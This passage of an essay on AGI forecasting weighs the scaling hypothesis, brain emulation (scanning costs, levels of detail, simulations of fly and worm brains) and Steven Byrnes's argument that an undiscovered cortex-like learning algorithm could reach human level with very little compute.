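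A defender of thresholds can say that the figure covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The figure also omits inference, and if a large model writes training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's training should count. Total resources may well have kept rising with capability, but a threshold based on total resources is much harder for an outsider to check than one based on training FLOP.

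The saving was also temporary. Post-training began at about 1% of the compute used for pretraining, so developers could multiply it many times without much effect on the total. Epoch cites an estimate that they could increase it tenfold every four months, which would make it as large as pretraining after eight months. Further growth would then require a larger total compute budget, so Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's account of Astra fits that forecast, though it lists investments without giving the FLOP used for each.

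### Different architectures at the same scale

If scale matters most, networks of different designs should perform about equally well when they have the same resources. Within the transformer family, they largely do. Kaplan and colleagues compared a wide network of 6 layers with a narrow one of 48. For models of equal size, their errors differed by less than 3%.

In their comparison of transformers with the older LSTMs, the LSTMs did as well near the start of a passage but worse further in, where earlier text becomes more useful. Gwern thought that recurrent networks of this kind would probably have worked too, and that the transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues only partly support this, because the transformer's advantage grew with scale. A large enough difference in efficiency also limits what anyone can afford to build with the less efficient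 design.

Newer designs come closer to matching the transformer. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe and colleagues trained several 8-billion-parameter models on the same text. One used Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary of earlier words, where the transformer looks back at each one directly. Mamba matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse at copying from its input and at learning from examples in the input. A hybrid of the two beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

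A believer in scale would say that these networks end up similar because data and computation largely determine what they learn, so the choice of architecture mainly affects the resources needed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives this view some support. It lists a finding that models' benchmark scores correlate well even across different subjects, so more training seems to raise many abilities together.

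A sceptic can explain the same results by a limitation that all these networks share. They learn to predict the same kind of text by the same method of adjusting parameters, and they stop learning when training ends. Comparing them can therefore show which network is more efficient, but not whether any network of this kind can reach general intelligence.

To choose between these readings, researchers need a task on which every current design scores near zero even as it is scaled up, and on which a system that learns differently succeeds. Reasoning models have solved nearly all of the first two sets of ARC-AGI puzzles, which once looked like such a task. A better candidate now is lasting retention of new experience, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero in the ten-ability exam. Proponents of scale can answer that no developer has yet trained hard for it. Nor has anyone shown that a different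 kind of system can do it at a useful scale, which the test also requires.

### What would count against the view

The scaling hypothesis predicts that AI will keep improving at most kinds of mental work as long as developers keep putting more resources into existing methods. If growth in computation slows, progress should slow too. New techniques should mostly get better results from the same amount of computation, and rival designs should perform about equally well on similar budgets. Models should also eventually meet Epoch's employee standard without a new principle of learning.

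A failure that persisted while resources grew a hundredfold would be much stronger evidence against this view than a single failure, which its supporters can always attribute to the model being too small. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about five years. If developers apply that increase to the three methods listed above and their models still can't retain what they learn at work, or still fail at jobs that a new employee masters in a few months, these methods probably lack something that scale does not supply.

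The hypothesis would also be seriously weakened if a system with a new way of learning matched the best models using a thousandth of their computation and data. The resource requirements of the old methods would then be irrelevant to when AGI arrives, as Yudkowsky argued would happen, even if those methods could eventually reach it.

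## Brain emulation

Brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's function by simulating its parts and their connections. Builders who doubt that current methods are enough, but don't want to wait for a new principle of learning, could use it to copy the brain, the one mechanism that everybody agrees works. The approach shares features with both sides of the argument about resources and mechanism. Like mechanism accounts, it ties AGI to a particular way of working, but builders can copy that way of working without understanding it. It also depends on resources that people can estimate in advance, including microscope time and human labour as well as computation.

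If brain emulation works, the computation it needs is an upper bound on what AGI requires, because that much would be enough even for builders who could model neurons without understanding how the mind works.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for emulating brains, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the inner workings that produce that behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if you asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it had none.

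### Scanning, translation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that builders of a brain emulation need only a database of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. The builders don't need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, much as a person can copy a page in a language she can't read. They do need to understand enough to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

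The first step is scanning, which destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the roadmap calls for a resolution of 5 nanometres within each slice. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a whole human brain scanned at 10 nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes.

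The second step, translation, turns the pictures into a model. Programs trace each neuron from slice to slice and find its synapses, and people correct the mistakes to produce a connectome, or wiring diagram. The model also needs numbers that the diagram lacks. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) lists these as the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal crosses it and the electrical properties of each neuron. Electron microscopes reveal little of the chemistry that sets these values, so modellers must infer them or measure them another way.

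In the third step, a computer runs the model, updating every part many times a second, and connects it to a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom expected simulating the body and surroundings to take a few hundred trillion FLOP/s, a tiny share of the total.

### Eleven levels of detail

The computation needed for the third step depends on how detailed the brain model is. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum physics. The table gives the roadmap's figures for running a human brain in real time at six of these levels.

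| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 to 2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5 | Currents and voltages in small sections of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 to 2087 |
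| 8 | Proteins and the states they are in | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 2052 to 2100 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 to 2201 |

These are the years in which $1 million would buy enough processing power. The earlier years assume that computing per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years, as supercomputer prices then suggested, and the later years assume that this growth takes 6.4 years, as with ordinary computers. A budget of $1 billion would make the dates 11 and 19 years earlier, respectively. So far, prices have fallen at a rate between the two. At the price Carlsmith gives for a data-centre chip in 2020, $1 million bought about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is a hundredth of what the faster trend implied for 2019 but about nine years ahead of the slower trend.

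In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most participants thought that something between levels 4 and 6 would be enough to emulate a brain. Level 6 needs ten million times as much computation as level 4. A thousand of today's AI chips, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, could run level 4 in real time. A gigawatt data centre with a million chips could run level 5 at a tenth of real speed, and running level 6 in real time would take ten thousand such data centres.

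The computing power required can vary even within a single level of detail. For level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom divide each neuron into about 10,000 sections. Carlsmith estimates that treating each neuron as one electrical unit instead would take only about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

At the coarser levels, memory is a bigger problem than speed. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 gigabytes, so the 8,000 terabytes needed for level 4 would fill about 28,000 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which one chip can manage, but 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would take four to seven chips.

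### Why nobody knows which level is enough

A coarse model of the brain can work only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that events at a larger scale don't depend on the details at a smaller one. Computers have it, so a program can imitate an old games console by reproducing the contents of its memory and the effect of each instruction, without simulating the currents in its circuits. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, nobody can predict the large swirls without following the small ones. If the brain lacked scale separation at every workable level, emulation would be infeasible.

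Because brains are noisy, Sandberg and Bostrom require only that an emulation behave as the original brain might have behaved with the same noise. That makes scale separation more likely, since details smaller than the noise can't matter much. But they also cite an experiment in which stimulating one neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed, so small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour.

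Researchers could settle the question by modeling the same brain at several levels of detail and checking which models match it, but they don't yet have the data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has simultaneously recorded more than 90% of the individual neurons in any animal's brain. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, and most are too slow to detect single spikes. When a model fails, its builders can't easily tell whether it has too little detail or has enough detail but the wrong parameter values.

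### Maps of fly and mouse brains

Scanning and translation have advanced furthest. In 2024 Dorkenwald and colleagues published the wiring diagram of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Checking it took 33 person-years. In a 2018 trial on part of a fly's brain, reconstructing one neuron took 11.2 hours of human work. By 2021 better software had cut this to 19 minutes.

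A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed, and Google and the Janelia research campus published it in full in September 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It covers about 166,000 neurons, including about 33,000 in the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body.

Mouse brains are much harder to map. The largest dense reconstruction so far, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That piece has nearly as many neurons as the fly's brain and about ten times as many synapses, but it is only about 0.2% of a mouse's brain by volume. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The map is not a simulation and has not reproduced any behaviour. Many of the nerve fibres are cut off at the edge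 of the block, so a model built from the map would lack much of the input that the tissue normally receives.

### Simulated flies

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the female fly's wiring diagram to simulate more than 127,000 neurons at roughly level 4. Every neuron in the model follows the same rule. It adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant that is the same for the whole brain. The team set the constant so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors made the neuron that extends its feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

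The model then predicted which neurons respond to tastes, and which ones a fly needs to feed and to groom its antennae. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. Shiu co-wrote that report, so the figure isn't an independent assessment. The model had no body and left out direct electrical connections between neurons. It treated dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory signals, though in a real brain they also change how other neurons respond. Its connections were fixed, so it couldn't learn.

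Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) instead used training to estimate the synapse strengths that a wiring diagram doesn't show. They built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect movement in film clips. After training, its neurons responded to movement much as real ones do, including those that respond most strongly to movement in one direction. The result depended heavily on having the right wiring. This suggests that researchers can estimate some of the missing strengths by training a correctly wired network on a task, at least where they know what the circuit is for.

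Realistic behaviour alone is weak evidence that a simulation copies a brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated fly a detailed body with 102 independent joint movements and taught it to walk and fly, including rapid turns. They controlled it with an ordinary artificial neural network, which they trained by reinforcement learning and by imitating real flies, without using a wiring diagram of a fly's brain.

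In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body. It claimed the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", as quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Its video shows the virtual fly walking, grooming and drinking. The brain model came from the 2024 work by Shiu, now a senior scientist at Eon. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), the program passes sensory signals to the model every 15 milliseconds and reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two types of neuron steer the fly, another sets its forward speed and another extends its feeding tube. The connection to vision was still in development.

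The female fly's wiring diagram covers the brain but not the nerve cord, so something other than the copied wiring had to turn a command to go faster into leg movements. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that Eon had released the code for its brain model but not for the link to the body, which was the new part. The demonstration also lacked measured synapse strengths, learning and most chemical signalling, so it is better evidence that fly circuits can drive some simple actions than that anyone has emulated a fly.

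The male fly's map includes the nerve cord, and within days of its release people were posting videos of simulated flies playing video games. Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly. He checked the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most didn't run a complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* was trained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. In other demonstrations, a flexible trained program produced most of the behavior, and the fly's wiring contributed little.

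### What the small animals suggest about the level

Shiu's results suggest that a crude model at level 4 can capture a good deal. But feeding and grooming are short, largely inborn responses. Mineault points out that wiring varies little from fly to fly and determines much of what a fly's circuits do, whereas much more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex. A model without learning could therefore reproduce a fly's reflexes well but a mammal's behavior badly.

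Research on the worm *C. elegans* shows the risk of relying on a wiring diagram alone. Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring diagram predicted, because neurons also released chemicals that acted outside the synapses. Simulated worms can crawl and combine simple sensory signals, but OpenWorm, a project that has been trying to simulate the worm since 2011, still hasn't matched the animal's learning or its ability to find food by smell.

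Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend starting with very detailed data from worms, flies and young zebrafish. Researchers could then remove one kind of detail at a time and see when the model stops behaving like the animal. This could show how much detail models of those species need, though a model of a mouse or a person might need more.

### Must a mind copy every neurotransmitter?

Neurotransmitters are the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. An invented character in Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* suggests that a computer may need to simulate the brain neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter to have general intelligence, since the brain is the only proof that such intelligence can exist. Yudkowsky insists that people really would argue this. The requirement is too vague to serve as a resource threshold, because by the roadmap's figures tracking neurotransmitter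 concentrations takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s and tracking single molecules takes 10⁴³.

The argument also rests on a confusion between copying one brain and building a mind. Yudkowsky grants that uploading a particular human might require that much detail. But AGI would require it only if every one of those chemical flows contributed to general intelligence and no simpler design could do the same job.

Sandberg and Bostrom's standards of success for brain emulation distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people do, from an individual emulation, which must also keep most of one person's memories and skills. AGI needs at most a species generic emulation. If the strengths of your synapses were different, you might remember a different childhood, but you could be just as intelligent. People also remain generally intelligent when they take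 drugs such as caffeine and antidepressants, which alter chemical signalling across the brain. General intelligence therefore doesn't require every chemical concentration to be exactly right, though it might still require the chemicals or something that has the same effect.

The best defense of the argument drops the claim about what is possible and relies on what people know. Nobody yet knows which chemical processes the brain needs in order to learn. Dopamine, for example, helps signal reward, and a model that leaves out its effects might reproduce a brain's reflexes but never learn anything new. People who copy a brain without understanding it can't safely leave anything out, so a very detailed simulation might be the only method they could trust.

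That is a good reason to expect the first emulations to need a lot of computing power, but it no longer supports a minimum computing requirement for AGI. Reinforcement learning programs already represent reward as a single number, without simulating any molecules. If researchers worked out what else dopamine does for learning, a program might do that with little computation too. The requirement would then fall as knowledge grew, which Yudkowsky argues is true of AGI in general.

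### Order, timing and cost

The expected order of advances is unusually definite for brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap goes from a worm to an insect or snail that can learn, then to mice or rats, larger mammals and finally humans, though they allow that an insect might come before the worm. Researchers could train an animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation remembers the training. By late 2026 nobody had completed even the first stage.

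Progress in brain emulation would barely raise scores on tests of AGI. Even a perfect emulation of a mouse would score close to zero on the ten-ability exam. Once the same methods worked on a human brain, human-level ability could arrive abruptly, without the steady improvement that the scaling hypothesis predicts.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals 10 to 20 years earlier. Eon, which is much more optimistic, planned in March 2026 to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. The largest detailed map then covered 0.2% of a mouse's brain, and the next projects described by Zanichelli and colleagues aim for only 2% to 3%. Eon might have a large simulation running by 2028, but without a complete map, the simulation couldn't be a copy of any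 particular mouse's brain.

The roadmap's dates also apply only to computers. Commercial demand pays for faster chips, but few people have a commercial reason to slice and scan whole brains. Sandberg and Bostrom considered progress in that work the hardest to forecast. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Scanning could easily cost more than computing. Reconstructing a neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a human's roughly 100 billion would cost $10 trillion. Mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace, so the actual cost today is probably higher. For human emulation to be affordable, the cost per neuron would have to fall at least a thousandfold, to 10 cents or less. At 10 cents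 per neuron, one human brain would still cost $10 billion.

The first emulation should also need far more computing power than later ones. Two participants in the 2007 workshop thought builders might have to start at level 8 or 9, then drop to level 4 or 5 once they understood the basics. Going from level 8 to level 4 would cut the computation a billionfold. Once a scan existed, extra copies would need only more hardware.

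### Why other AI may come first

Sandberg and Bostrom themselves list AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation. An emulation has to get every important part of a brain right, while an AI developer can take one useful idea and ignore the rest. For example, a fly tracks its heading with a ring of neurons, and a patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. An engineer who understands this can write a compass program in a few lines without emulating the fly's brain.

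Choosing a level of detail makes such discoveries more likely, because researchers have to learn which processes matter for learning and memory before they know what a model can leave out. Somebody could use that knowledge in an artificial network years before anyone scans a human brain for emulation. Some researchers hope to extract the cortex's learning rule this way.

But brain data doesn't automatically produce such ideas. Neuroscientists still can't fully explain the worm's behaviour from its wiring diagram. If the human brain proved equally hard to interpret, a well-funded scanning project could in principle produce a working emulation before anyone understood how it worked. The project would still have to overtake ordinary AI, which has far more funding. But progress in AI also helps emulation, because better software for tracing neurons has already removed much of the human labour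 from mapping brains.

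## An undiscovered learning algorithm like the cortex's

If most of human intelligence comes from one way of learning, developers might be able to write that as a program and let it learn the rest, without copying a whole brain. Steven Byrnes expects AGI to arrive this way. According to Doom Debates' 2026 *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he did a postdoc in physics and has worked on AGI safety since 2021. His is a mechanism account because he thinks AGI needs a kind of learning that no current system has. But he also thinks this learning takes very little computation, and his estimates of the resources needed are among the lowest anyone has proposed.

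### The argument

In 2025 Byrnes argued roughly as follows:

- The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers of cells, and its initial settings are random.
- The design of the whole brain fits in the genome. People have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify hair follicles and everything else in the body.
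- This one design, which evolution changed little after our ancestors parted from those of chimpanzees, produced farming, science, computers and rockets. None of these has much to do with life on the African savannah, so the algorithm must be general.
- Large language models (LLMs) don't have it.
- A fairly simple and far more efficient learning algorithm therefore remains to be found.

Byrnes points out that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. A correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that learned to see, speak and do science, but existing simulations are too rudimentary to do this.

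That shows that nobody understands the cortex, but not that LLMs lack its abilities. To argue that they do, Byrnes points to what LLMs can't do. Groups of people can found a company and build it to $1 billion in annual revenue, but no group of AIs can do so without human help. He expects that LLMs never will ("not soon, not ever"), whatever data, reinforcement learning or supporting software developers add. He didn't defend this prediction in 2025.

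A commenter replied that most people couldn't run such a company either, since nearly everyone works for a manager who sets the tasks. The comparison between groups is fair, but it is a harder test than matching one ordinary person, so an AI could fail Byrnes's test and still be an AGI by some of the definitions in the first section.

### What the genome shows

As the section on data explained, the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained LLM, so an adult's knowledge must come mostly from learning. The genome's size is much weaker evidence that the learning algorithm is simple. At 50 characters a line, its 750 megabytes could hold 15 million lines of code. A basic program for training a language model takes a few thousand, not counting standard libraries. Most of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, but even a small part of it could hold an algorithm far more complicated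 than a transformer's.

Some commenters also objected that the brain plainly isn't simple. Byrnes answers in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* that building a brain-like AGI takes much less understanding than explaining the brain. He compares it to training an image-recognition network, which people can do without knowing how the finished network tells a cat from a dog. This is a good answer if the brain's complexity arises during learning, but if much of it is in the inborn wiring, engineers would have to reproduce that wiring too.

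The step about farming and rockets is also weaker for farming, which extended skills that people already had. *Against the Grain* by James C. Scott, which one commenter cited, describes hunter-gatherers encouraging useful plants and burning land to attract game. Nobody has found a similar precursor for rocketry, so the step still holds for science and engineering.

### One algorithm or many

Steven Pinker denies that a single "wonder algorithm" is behind intelligence. He sees the mind as a collection of specialised systems that evolution shaped for different problems. If he is right, an engineer who worked out how people learn to see would still have to work out language and planning, and AI would improve piece by piece.

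Animal experiments give Byrnes some support. Von Melchner and colleagues (2000) redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway for hearing. The ferrets later responded to lights using what would normally have been auditory cortex. The same tissue can evidently learn to process sight or sound, though this is little evidence about language, which ferrets don't have.

Byrnes and Pinker both cite Nicaraguan Sign Language as evidence. From the late 1970s, new schools in Nicaragua brought together deaf children who had no shared language, and the children created one, with a grammar that no adult had taught them. Byrnes concludes that the brain doesn't learn by imitation the way LLMs do. He says an LLM trained on no grammatical text would never start producing any. Pinker used the same children in *The Language Instinct* (1994) to argue that people are born with an instinct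 specifically for language. The case is consistent with both views, because on either one the grammar came from something other than imitation.

A commenter countered with an experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*. They put several agents in a simple simulated world, gave them shared goals and let them send one another symbols that had no meaning at first. Without examples to copy, the agents came to use particular symbols for places, actions and each other, and to combine them.

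These agents were small neural networks with a handful of goals, and their signals were nothing like a full human language. Still, they invented the signals because these helped them reach their goals. The experiment therefore supports Byrnes's view that imitation is the wrong model for this kind of learning. But it weakens his case that getting beyond imitation requires an undiscovered algorithm, since reinforcement learning with ordinary networks did so at least partly.

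### An AGI on one graphics card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimates the hardware that an AGI would need about three years after the method for building one becomes widely known. By AGI he means a program that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives a 75% chance that a gaming computer of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better. Forecasters on the website Metaculus, whose test of AGI was easier, expected it to need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,600 times what the card can do.

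Byrnes estimates the brain's speed from the lower end of Carlsmith's count of spikes crossing synapses, 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ a second. If each spike counts as 1 FLOP, the brain does at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, compared with 8 × 10¹³ for the card.

Byrnes thinks the true requirement is lower still, because a programmer who understands an algorithm doesn't have to simulate the hardware it ran on. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which is far faster than simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. He also cites a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz. Good enough imitations of it ran on 25-megahertz machines, but a programmer who wanted a perfect one struggled to make it run on a 3-gigahertz computer, which is a thousand times faster than the console. Byrnes guesses that understanding the brain's algorithm would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 100,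 though he admits he gives no justification for the number.

His estimate for memory is more surprising. He supposes that GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes and that it knows about 100 times as many facts and words as a person does. He also supposes that this kind of knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex:

100 gigabytes ÷ 100 × 10 = 10 gigabytes

Ten gigabytes is only about a thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The card can read 10¹² bytes a second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

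In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. Storing that much text would take about 3 gigabytes even with good compression. Byrnes also accepted that he had confused what a brain knows with how much it could store. A learner may need spare capacity to keep track of many unlikely ideas in case one turns out to be right. He left his probabilities unchanged, because he had already allowed for errors of this size. But if the true figure is near his new limit, one card isn't enough, because it has 24 gigabytes of memory.

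Some commenters thought he was counting the wrong thing. One argued that an efficient circuit is usually much larger than the information in it. Graphics cards reach full speed only on dense blocks of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse. Filling the gaps with zeros would raise the requirement to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The card would also have to fetch the synapses from memory repeatedly, so one brain would need about 100 cards. A chip engineer counted one byte per synapse and got 68 terabytes.

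| | Byrnes's estimate | RTX 4090 | Commenters' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, in FLOP/s | At most 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹³ | About 10¹⁷ |
| Memory | 10 gigabytes, later up to 100 | 24 gigabytes | 68 terabytes |
| Memory traffic, in bytes per second | Less than 10¹² | 10¹² | 10¹⁴ |

Byrnes replied that if the brain used so many synapses to save computation, it should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does, but he calculated that GPT-3 gets ten times as much as the brain. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter, GPT-3's advantage falls to about a factor of three, and a commenter who assumed a slower brain found the two roughly equal. The comparison is too rough to show whether a compact version of the brain's circuits exists, and nobody can find out for certain without knowing the brain's learning algorithm.

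If the objections are right, fewer people could build an AGI, but some could still afford to. The chip engineer's version needs 960 data-centre chips and perhaps $50 million, which is too much for a hobbyist but trivial for a large AI company. Byrnes's own biggest doubt is that researchers might miss one of the brain's important principles and make up for it with brute force. AGI could then arrive without the efficient algorithm his estimate assumes.

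### Training on ten chips

A brain does about as much computation per year while it is learning as it does afterwards, so Byrnes estimates that producing a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times the computation of a year of her work. For AI, he cites Karnofsky's estimate that training takes several hundred million times the computation of running the system for a year.

In 2025 Byrnes claimed that the right algorithm, starting from random settings, could reach human level with a thousandth of the training compute of the LLMs of 2022. He was referring to GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the algorithm would need 2 × 10²² FLOP. Spread over 20 years, that is 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which fits his estimate for the brain. Ten modern AI chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each could complete the training in about three weeks, close to the couple of weeks he expects.

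He also suggests that a single consumer card might do it in many months, but 2 × 10²² FLOP would take more than seven years at the card's full speed. The shorter time depends on further reductions in compute, such as the unexplained factor of 100.

### A sudden arrival

Based on these figures, Byrnes expects very little warning before superintelligence, which is AI that works things out much better and faster than people in almost every field. Once the new kind of AI does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, he thinks reaching superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the change to take two years at most, and perhaps no longer than a single training run.

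He expects this because the new AI won't start by copying people. LLMs became useful quickly because they learned human knowledge from text, but he thinks they can't go much beyond that knowledge. He compares the new AI to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program from nothing to the level of a skilled human is hard, but getting it far beyond that level then takes little extra work. Developers could also give an artificial brain more neurons, run it faster or copy it.

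Byrnes considers an objection in the style of Paul Christiano, who has argued for gradual progress. The objection is that developers could use extra speed and size to make up for their AI's weaknesses before it reaches human level, so these advantages would not all arrive at once afterwards. Byrnes answers that progress would be slow only if some bottleneck took years to fix but didn't stop the AI from being impressive, and he can't think of one. That isn't much evidence that no such bottleneck exists, because nobody has seen the technology.

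He finds some further support in the history of LLMs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, he draws on the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues and concludes that, apart from the transformer itself and good settings for it, better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018. As a check, he takes nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 for $73 in training costs, where OpenAI paid about $43,000 in 2019. He guesses that the 600-fold saving breaks down like this:

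| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Tuning for particular hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

If researchers find most of the possible efficiency gains soon after discovering a new learning algorithm, a brain-like one would also become efficient soon after its discovery. A commenter on the first version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that Byrnes had left reinforcement learning out of his count of efficiency gains. Reinforcement learning gave LLMs abilities in mathematics and programming that were far out of reach for GPT-4. If it counts, LLMs kept improving for years through a series of discoveries, a pattern Byrnes doesn't expect with a brain-like algorithm.

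He thinks small teams could make the discovery and that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train an AGI. Limits on large training runs would do little to stop them. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is 500 times what he thinks an AGI needs.

But many past discoveries saved more computation at larger scales, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. If the next one does too, a team with ten chips might overlook it. Byrnes would answer that the advantage of the brain's algorithm is visible even with little computation, but that is the claim in dispute.

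### Why nobody has found it yet

An algorithm this valuable should already have attracted a lot of effort, which is a reason to doubt that it remains undiscovered. Byrnes's main answer is that the cortex exists and nobody knows how it works, so there must be something left to discover. He concedes that hugely profitable inventions rarely appear many years after they become possible, but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with a $1 million prize for a proof, and points out that a proof can take decades to find and still be elegant.

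Cheaper computing might speed up the discovery of such an algorithm. A commenter estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps a human lifetime's worth of computation, cost about $200,000 and would cost $30,000 five years later. Many more laboratories will then be able to try brain-like algorithms at full scale. The commenter thought that this alone shouldn't raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

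This argument is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's own figures. If training takes only 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, many laboratories have had enough computation for years. Either the algorithm is hard to find for reasons that money doesn't fix, or it needs more computation than he thinks.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) estimates the wait for a new paradigm from history alone. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years has a T ÷ (T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance that nothing as important arrives in the next three years is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a successor by 2029. For a change as big as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. In 2025 Byrnes said "probably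 5 to 25 years", so the two differ little on timing.

They disagree about what happens next. Astral Codex Ten expects the big AI companies to look seriously for a new method only when LLMs stop improving, and expects progress to continue from there at about the old rate. Reasoning models, the nearest recent case, fit that prediction better, since they came from a large company and sped up progress without a sudden leap. Byrnes can reply that they were still LLMs and so are weak evidence about a different kind of AI.

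More money is now going into the search. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who think LLMs have the wrong structure or learn in the wrong way. Byrnes had expected the important work to come from people who experiment with toy models and publish the results.

### Whether LLMs are missing only a part

Even if Byrnes is right that LLMs lack something the brain has, the missing part may not be in the cortex. A commenter who had modelled the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex that help select actions, thought that the cortex and a transformer do roughly the same kind of thing, which is to build a model that predicts the world. On this view, AGI would be an LLM with some additions.

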